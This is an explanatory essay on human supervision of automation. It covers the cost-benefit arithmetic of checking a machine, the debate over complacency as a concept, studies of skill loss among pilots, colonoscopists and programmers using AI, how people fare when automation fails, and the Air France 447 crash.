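Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and reveals 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, to sort out. Checking then saves time on average when p is above 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), which is 0.625%. The table shows what happens over 1,000 invoices.

| Error rate | Errors | Minutes lost if the clerk checks everything | Minutes lost if the clerk checks nothing |
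|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.625% | 6.25 | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 5,400 | 2,000 |

The clerk should check every invoice when the error rate is 2%, which will catch 80% of the errors, but should check none when the rate is 0.2%, and so will catch no errors. The firm loses 2,000 minutes at the lower error rate, compared with 9,000 at the higher one, though anyone who measured only the detection rate would think that oversight had collapsed.

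A very reliable machine can still be worth checking if its errors do enough harm. If an error wasted 100,000 minutes instead of 1,000, checking would save time on average at any error rate above 0.00625%, so the clerk should check even the better program. A pilot has the same reason to watch a reliable autopilot, because a failure can kill everyone on board.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how likely a check is to find an error. If errors are so well hidden that a check finds only 10% of them, checking saves time on average only when the error rate is above 5%, assuming the original loss of 1,000 minutes. So unless the stakes are high, a sensible person will put little effort into looking for silent failures, because they are so hard to find.

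Checking has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Prinzel found that people who were confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but they were also more limited in how they managed their workload and more prone to other "hazardous states of awareness", such as daydreaming and tunnel vision.

Invoices arrive one at a time, but much of supervisory control involves a process that runs continuously, where the question is how often to look. Suppose failures occur r times per hour, and each one costs h minutes for every hour that nobody notices it. If the operator looks every T hours, looking costs c/T minutes per hour. A failure lasts T/2 hours on average before the next look, so failures cost rhT/2 minutes per hour. If failures are rare and a look always reveals them, the total is smallest when

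T = √(2c / rh).

If a look takes 5 minutes, a failure wastes 10 minutes for every hour it goes unnoticed, and failures happen once every 100 hours, the operator should look every 10 hours. If failures happen once every 10,000 hours, the operator should look every 100 hours. So when the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the operator should look a tenth as often.

Each failure will then go unnoticed for about 50 hours instead of 5. But there will be a hundredth as many failures, so the total harm falls by a factor of ten. Bainbridge's view of reliability and that of Wiener and Curry can therefore both be right.

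These calculations describe what a sensible person would do, but the experiments suggest that people don't follow them very closely. In the study by Foroughi and colleagues, people divided their attention about equally among the displays, although the automation on the worst display missed six times as large a share of faults as the automation on the best. In the 1993 experiment, people neglected even the worse of the two machines with constant reliability, whose track record was too poor to justify it.

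Watching less might also have been sensible because a volunteer in a laboratory loses almost nothing by missing a gauge. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about people whose mistakes have serious consequences. Either way, we can't assume that people who watch less have weighed the risks correctly.

### When the rule misleads

The clerk doesn't know the true error rate and has to estimate it from experience. A program that makes errors on 2% of invoices has about a 36% chance of processing the first 50 without an error. A clerk who stops checking at that point is making a mistake, because checking is still worthwhile at a 2% error rate.

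To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.625%, the clerk would need about 480 invoices in a row that were known to be correct. Because checks miss a fifth of errors, the clerk would need about 600 in a row that had passed a check, and few people wait that long before deciding that a program is fine.

Once the clerk stops checking, the absence of known errors is no longer evidence of good performance, but the clerk may still feel that a good run is getting longer. The simple rule includes only the errors that a check might catch today. A check also helps the clerk estimate the error rate, so some checks are worth making even when pqL is less than c.

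Even a good estimate can go out of date. Suppose the clerk checks one invoice in 20, and a software update raises the error rate from 0.2% to 5%. Each invoice now has a 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2% chance of containing an error that the clerk catches. On average, the clerk will catch the first error after 500 invoices, which will contain about 25 errors. A clerk who checked every invoice would catch one after about 25 invoices. So although spot checks take little effort to show that a program is generally good, they are slow to reveal that it has just become bad.

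A long record can also come from the wrong conditions. On the cruise ship that Strauch described, the relevant risk was that the navigation system would fail when its settings didn't match the sea. Its steering record with the right settings was a poor guide to that risk.

The rule can also mislead when the person who does the checking doesn't bear the full loss from an error. Suppose the clerk spends the 5 minutes, but customers and colleagues bear most of the 1,000-minute loss and the clerk bears only 50 minutes of it. Checking is then worthwhile for the clerk only above an error rate of 5 / (0.8 × 50), or 12.5%. At a 2% error rate, not checking is sensible for the clerk but bad overall. An employer can create the same problem by setting a quota that leaves no time for checks. Telling this clerk to trust the program less would be pointless, since the clerk may know exactly how often it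 goes wrong.

### Is complacency a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further than Moray and questioned whether complacency was a scientific concept. They used it as their main example of a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation that experts have adopted without making it more precise. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a big idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could show them to be false, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

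Prinzel blames a 1987 plane crash partly on the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation. That August, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 crashed just after taking off from Detroit, killing more than 150 people. The crew had not used the taxi checklist to make sure that the flaps and slats, which help the wings produce lift at low speed, were extended. The system that should have warned them wasn't working.

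But if skipping the checklist is the evidence that the crew were complacent, complacency can't also explain why they skipped it. An investigator would need to know how often these pilots used the checklist on other flights, and whether something interrupted them on this one.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. An investigator knows that a check would have been worthwhile on this flight, whereas the crew could only have known how likely it was to be worthwhile. If thousands of crews skip a check and one of them crashes, only that crew is likely to be called complacent. The other crews may have been just as careless, or the decision may have been reasonable for all of them. The crash alone doesn't tell us which. (For a check that takes a minute and could prevent a crash, it is hard to believe that skipping it was reasonable.)

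Written procedures don't fully settle whether someone is watching too little. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that a procedure describes work as someone imagined it, which always differs from work as people actually do it. They also argue that breaking a rule can be safer in an unusual situation. If a company tells its clerks to check every invoice when checking isn't worth the time, one who checks only some is breaking the rule but isn't necessarily complacent.

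Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel, and to an earlier paper by Dekker and David Woods. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which the critics had dismissed as folk models. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be shown to be false. For example, a researcher can pause a simulation before anything has gone wrong and ask a pilot for the aircraft's altitude. A wrong answer is evidence of poor situation awareness that doesn't depend on a bad outcome.

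This is a good reply on those three concepts, but complacency isn't one of them. So Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, seem to go too far in saying that the 2008 paper "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique. They were answering Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma, who had cited the critique in 2024 to help argue that the whole field was fading.

Endsley and Sasangohar's main evidence is Endsley's own review of 243 studies. In 89% of the studies that used objective measures of situation awareness, those measures predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. They reject a rival analysis that found only weak links, arguing that it didn't account for which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. A correlation of 0.46 is respectable, though it means that awareness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance.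 It supports the view that situation awareness is real and useful, but it doesn't show that a crew who missed something were complacent.

The experiments offer the best defence of complacency against the charge that nothing could refute it. Bagheri and Jamieson compared people's looking patterns with an optimal one and concluded that they didn't fit complacency. Foroughi and colleagues looked for an effect of reliability on monitoring and found almost none. Results like these show that researchers are testing a claim that could be false, even if they disagree about what to call it.

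Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. Recording how often someone looks at a gauge is one way to do this. Parasuraman, who co-wrote the 2008 reply, also moved in this direction. In their 2010 review, he and Manzey judge complacency against a standard or optimal rate of monitoring, and so concede much of Moray's point.

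The charge of relabelling still seems right about many accident reports, where nobody recorded how often the crew looked and nobody worked out how often they should have. It will probably remain a problem for systems that fail once in several years, because their failure rates are too uncertain to calculate with much precision how often someone should look. An investigator can still find out whether someone looked less often than colleagues doing the same job.

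## How quickly do skills fade when a machine does the work?

Skill at handling controls can last for months or years with little practice, while skill at planning and diagnosis seems to fade within months. Most of the evidence comes from people who stopped doing a task altogether. Researchers know much less about people who stay on the job while a machine does part of it, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. The best-known medical study of such people found that experienced doctors got worse within three months, but AI may not have been the cause.

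People who start work after the machine arrives may also never acquire the skill. A *New England Journal of Medicine* review calls them "never-skilled", according to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*. The review also describes the risk of "mis-skilled" trainees, who pick up the AI's errors. They would make especially poor overseers, because the AI's mistakes would look right to them.

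### Pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of where the aircraft was. Aviation rules follow the same pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

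*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, pooled 189 results from 53 articles and also found that skills fade with disuse. After more than a year without practice, people scored about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Physical skills declined less than cognitive ones.

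Airline pilots who have an autopilot can still practise by switching it off, and they are supposed to follow what it does and check its calculations. Casner and colleagues therefore tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a realistic simulator. The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used, with a copilot who did what they asked but never pointed out a problem.

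To test hand-flying, the experimenters had pilots turn off the autopilot and, on some flights, the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They tested navigation by taking away the computer that stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress, so pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart. They also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted pilots to them.

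| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Flying an arrival on autopilot | Off course on 0 of 48 assignments, off speed on 4 of 48, off altitude on 1 of 48 |
| Flying an arrival without autopilot or flight director | Off course on 1 of 48 assignments, off speed on 7 of 48, off altitude on 5 of 48 |
| Navigating without the computer | 7 of 16 pilots misjudged where to abandon the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude |
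| Dealing with faulty instruments | Pilots noticed 47 of 48 faults, cross-checked other instruments for 36 and correctly diagnosed 37 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to use the beacons, since 15 of the 16 tuned them correctly, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the automation has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

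The airspeed fault caused the most trouble. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better on any of the faults, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

The results from Casner and colleagues are good evidence that experienced pilots can hand-fly competently and still navigate badly. They are weaker evidence that automation made the pilots worse, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. For the same reasons, we can't tell from the study how fast any skill faded.

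Differences in practice could also explain the contrast between the two kinds of skill. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, whereas none practised navigating by beacon. But only two practised with the flight director off as well, and the pilots still flew fairly well with both off, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole contrast.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose the skill unless they follow along while the computer navigates. If so, supervising a machine attentively would be a kind of practice. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8, and pilots who were already worse at navigating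 might also be less interested in it.

Skills can also fade over much longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes 2018 research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They forgot at some point in those years, but the research doesn't show whether it was in the first year or the tenth.

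### Doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. The system was on some days and off others, so *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could measure how well doctors still found adenomas without it.

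A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

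The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate per examination as before. But these adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a change of up to about half.

The main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 (including those with AI). Tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues say that Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, so the patients may have differed too. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which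 would have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

The drop was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at clinics that started with high ones. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by more ordinary ones without anyone's skill changing.

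I̶t is also odd that doctors did no better with the AI switched on.

With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% on their own before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Trials of such systems typically show a gain of about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had got worse only when the AI was off, their rate with it should have risen above 28.4%. Either they had become so dependent on the AI that they did no better with it than they had before, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered their rates both with and without it. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

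Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI looks good in trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group use it on other days and have become worse without it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing whole sites. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that got the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at sites that didn't, so most of the benefit of AI is probably real. The trial didn't measure how well doctors at the sites with devices could do without them, so it doesn't show whether they lost skill.

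Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. For example, a doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark something might search less actively when it is off. A habit like that could form quickly, and might disappear just as quickly after a warning or a few weeks without AI. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

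*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of that study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Until someone runs a study with a proper comparison group, the Polish result is a reason to look harder for deskilling in medicine, but fairly weak evidence of how fast it happens.

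### People who never learn

The evidence that AI can stop people learning a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior software engineers as they learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. During a 35-minute task, half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete correct code. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

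The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the score gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Engineers without AI made more errors during the task, and the researchers think fixing those errors taught them to debug.

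Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people with no AI. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn or better at programming.

Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the lower scores. But they measured learning over about half an hour. Someone who uses Trio every day for a year might catch up, or might keep leaving the hard parts to the AI and fall further behind. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies this as a general gap in the evidence. Experiments can measure learning in small groups, while usage data cover millions of people but don't show what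 they have learned.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs, such as which functions the code contained and what would happen if a line changed. Those who used the agent built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

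This loss is different from the one Shen and Tamkin found. A student might be able to write such a program and still not know how this one works, because the agent wrote it. Bainbridge's operators had the same problem when they took over a process they hadn't been controlling. Students seem to be aware of it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), about 64% of students said they understood code they had written better than code from an AI, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

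Balepur and colleagues also asked the students to add features to their games without the agent. Those who had built their games with the agent did slightly better, probably because they started from more complete games. They did worse when the researchers adjusted for how good the original game was, but this comparison is hard to interpret because a student who built a good game without the agent is probably a better programmer than one who built an equally good game with it.

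Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks this small, which leaves users fewer errors to learn from, but they may also give better explanations to users who ask for them.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to everyday work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they spent less time reading documentation and stepping through code to see what it does, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they spent about as much time debugging as before. If so, they are still practicing the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, although they may be using AI for that too.

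### Do you have to be able to do the work to judge it?

Losing a skill matters for oversight only if the overseer needs it. An overseer who has to take over needs the skill unless the technology improves enough to handle its own failures. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry about younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery. They didn't know how to open the abdomen, and he wondered how they would deal with complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

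Many overseers never take over from the machine and only judge whether its work is good enough. This sometimes takes much less skill than doing the work. For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 is right.

In colonoscopy, the skill a doctor needs to catch an AI's error depends on the type of error. If the AI marks a harmless fold of tissue, the doctor only has to look at the marked spot and recognise that it is harmless. If the AI misses an adenoma, the doctor has to find it without a mark, as if working alone. So if the Polish doctors really did become worse at finding adenomas, they lost some of the skill they need to catch the ones the AI misses.

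The pilots in Casner's study noticed almost every instrument fault but diagnosed only about three-quarters of them. An overseer who can stop the machine and call an expert only needs to notice that something is wrong, but a pilot in the air has to work out which instrument to trust.

In programming, the relevant skills are probably reading and debugging code, more than writing it, which is why Shen and Tamkin focused their quiz on debugging, reading and concepts. Balepur and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that skill helps people judge a machine's work. Among students who used the agent, those who had done badly on an initial web programming test built games as good as everyone else's but understood them much less well.

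Even this doesn't show that skilled people catch more errors, because the students answered questions about their code and didn't have to find faults in it. Some people may also be good at multiple-choice questions about web programming, which would raise their scores on both tests. A better experiment would have some people do a task by hand for a year while others only supervised a machine doing it, then ask both groups to find the same machine errors. None of the studies by Casner, Budzyń, or Shen and Tamkin did this.

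Skill doesn't guarantee careful judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also note that experts rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as programming in an unfamiliar language.

Evidence from a wider range of tasks suggests that people who are worse than the machine usually make poor checkers. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, reported by Medical Economics, found that combining the two improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI alone was better.

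Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and its reliability is a. An overseer catches a share d of its wrong answers, but also overrules a share f of its right ones. The overseer improves the results only if

(1 − a)d > af.

If a machine is right 95% of the time, an overseer who catches 30% of its errors adds 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Overruling 1% of the machine's right answers loses 0.95 points, so the overseer still helps. At 2%, the loss is 1.9 points, and the machine would do better alone. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the same overseer lowers accuracy by overruling more than about 0.3% of its right answers.

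An overseer can be much worse than the machine at the task and still be useful if they can tell when it is wrong. They may be able to tell because they have information the machine lacks. A clerk who knows that a customer moved last month can correct the address on an invoice, even if the program that prepared it is far better at everything else.

The arithmetic also gives all errors equal weight. In many jobs, wrongly rejecting good work only causes a delay, while letting a serious error through can kill people. An overseer who lowers the average accuracy may still be worth having, but only if they catch the serious errors.

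## What happens when automation fails and a person must take over?

In laboratory experiments, people who take over from a failed machine usually do worse than people who were already doing the task by hand, and they tend to do even worse when the machine had been doing more of the work. Researchers disagree about whether this also applies to professionals in realistic conditions. The most direct test, with nuclear power plant crews, found no such effect but had several weaknesses.

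A person taking over from failed automation must notice the failure and then work out what state the system is in. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, treats these as two parts of the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone can notice a failure immediately and still not understand what is happening. Parasuraman's gauge-watching experiments measured the first part, detection.

### Losing track within a single session

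In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose driving routes. One group had no help, and the others used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. Depending on the group, the system recommended a route, carried out its choice if the person agreed, carried it out unless the person objected, or acted alone. Then the system failed and everyone had to choose without it.

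People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide, especially those who had left everything to it. They also had lower situation awareness. They still knew the basic facts about the trip, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the choice of route. Endsley and Kiris think this was most likely because they had been taking in information passively instead of using it to make decisions.

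Deskilling can't explain this result, because nobody forgets how to compare routes during one experiment. People must have lost something more temporary, like the feel for the process that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build up. The failure slowed them down. A short delay hardly matters when choosing a route, but it could be fatal in an aircraft.

In *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) varied which parts of a task the computer did. In normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they also recovered worse when it failed. When the computer made the choices, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness. Being "in the loop" therefore has more than one part, and a person can understand a situation well without being ready to take control.

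### How the cost grows with the degree of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it handles later stages, or if it has more authority within a stage.

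Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
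|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020).

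A designer would need to know how large these effects are, and the correlations don't reveal that. Suppose more automation saves G minutes each time it works and costs an extra H minutes each time it fails, and that it fails in a share f of cases. It saves time on average if

(1 − f)G > fH.

If automation saves 1 minute when it works and wastes 200 when it fails, it saves time overall as long as it fails in fewer than about 1 in 200 cases. A designer could reasonably accept much worse takeovers for a small routine gain, provided failures are rare enough and kill no one.

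There is also less evidence on failures than on routine work. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five showed a decline with more automation, and the other four showed little or no decline. Competing tasks, which mattered so much for detecting failures, made no clear difference to performance after a breakdown, but there were too few experiments to rule one out. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

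Onnasch and colleagues' most influential finding is that the trade-off is steepest when the machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, more automation correlated with better routine performance (0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, just as people remember words better if they came up with them.

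The boundary is plausible, but there is rather little direct evidence for it. Although the correlation of −0.90 is strong, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey and Onnasch's own group in Berlin.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had airline pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with an aid that either showed where ice was forming or recommended what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than pilots with none, particularly if the aid recommended actions.

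*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) describes a simulated combat flight in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapons themselves than when the computer also released them. This suggests that people stay more alert when they keep the last step of a task. The pilots never had to take over from a failed computer, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about takeovers.

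### Do professional crews show the same trade-off?

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews each worked through four scenarios. In one they followed procedures by hand, and in the other three a computer did progressively more of the work.

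Each scenario began with a routine test, about half an hour long, of the system that relieves excess pressure. One relief valve stuck open, so the automatic procedure couldn't continue and the crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a fault elsewhere, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the plant use the system again, and the crew had to deal with the same stuck valve.

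Crews responded to the failures about as quickly and as well with more automation as with less. Their workload didn't change significantly, and their situation awareness appeared to improve with more automation, though the lumberjack effect predicts that it would get worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, mainly because a valve had failed while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. They would have expected the crews to do worse if the computer had suddenly become unavailable or given wrong instructions. This objection is only partly convincing. Automation often stops working because something it depends on has failed, as it did over the Atlantic in 2009, and the crews did have to step in. But the computer never gave them wrong instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how professionals cope with a machine that does the wrong thing without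 signalling a problem.

The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The apparent improvement may therefore have little to do with what the crews knew when the valve stuck.

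With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a substantial effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the average change was at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the change across crews. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. That makes a large effect less likely. But each crew faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, and after the first one it can't have been much of a surprise.

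The operators said they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given this more weight. Experienced operators may well notice a risk that a few simulated faults don't reveal, though they may also just dislike an unfamiliar system.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), described other simulator studies with similar results. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and the statistics imply there were only six. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, while operators dealt with whatever it couldn't handle. Specialists reviewed 144 moments when operators might have been out of the loop and judged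 that they probably were in 17. After examining those 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

They also tried to rank six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, using records of which automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people stepped in. They could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. This is a serious problem for applying the lumberjack effect to a real plant, where hundreds of devices switch on and off and nobody sets a single level of automation. In a response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that laboratory results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in them.

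That seems too strong, since the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's simulator did show the expected pattern. The nuclear studies are good evidence that more automation doesn't always make takeovers noticeably worse. Nuclear operators work in teams, follow written procedures and train for faults, any of which could reduce the decline in performance. But these studies are too small to show that the decline is negligible.

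### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, while the plane was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The two copilots discussed the turbulence ahead, turned slightly left and slowed down. Then the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, apparently iced up.

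The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next, after searchers recovered them from the Atlantic nearly two years later. The main danger was a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot in the right seat says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60. |
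| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees and the plane climbs. |
| 02:10:36 | The left display shows the correct speed again after 29 seconds. The plane has slowed by about 50 knots. |
| 02:10:47 | The other copilot has asked several times for a descent. The nose is down to about 6 degrees and the rolling has stopped. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
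| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The pilot keeps pulling up. The plane peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 02:11:37 | The other copilot takes control, but the first takes it back almost at once. Neither announces it. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops after 54 seconds. The plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
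| About 02:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings return and the stall warning starts again. |
| 02:13:32 | The pilot says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. Soon afterwards, both copilots move their controls at the same time. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends. The nose is still 16 degrees up. |

The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

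The crew noticed the failure. The pilot took the controls immediately, and within eleven seconds his colleague had correctly said what was wrong. Complacency and the vigilance decrement therefore explain very little here. The crew had trouble with the second part of Endsley's problem, because they knew something had failed but not what the plane was doing.

This fits Bainbridge's account of taking over well. The copilots suddenly went from watching to flying, at night and in turbulence, with unreliable instruments. The flight computers had also switched to a mode with fewer protections against a stall. A pilot who had been flying by hand would have lost the same speed readings, but would have known which nose angle and thrust had been keeping the plane level, and could have held them. Doing so would plausibly have saved the flight, although nobody can test this.

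Lack of practice may have contributed too. In the previous six months, the pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for, say, five minutes each time, he had less than three hours of manual flying, probably none of it at cruising altitude, where a plane responds differently to the controls.

But this is deskilling only if the pilot once had the skill. According to the BEA, both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but neither had practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The captain's records include a high-altitude exercise from 1997, but he was out of the cockpit when the trouble began. So the copilots may have been closer to the "never-skilled" than to experts whose skills had faded. Training could have addressed this gap whether or not the plane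 had an autopilot.

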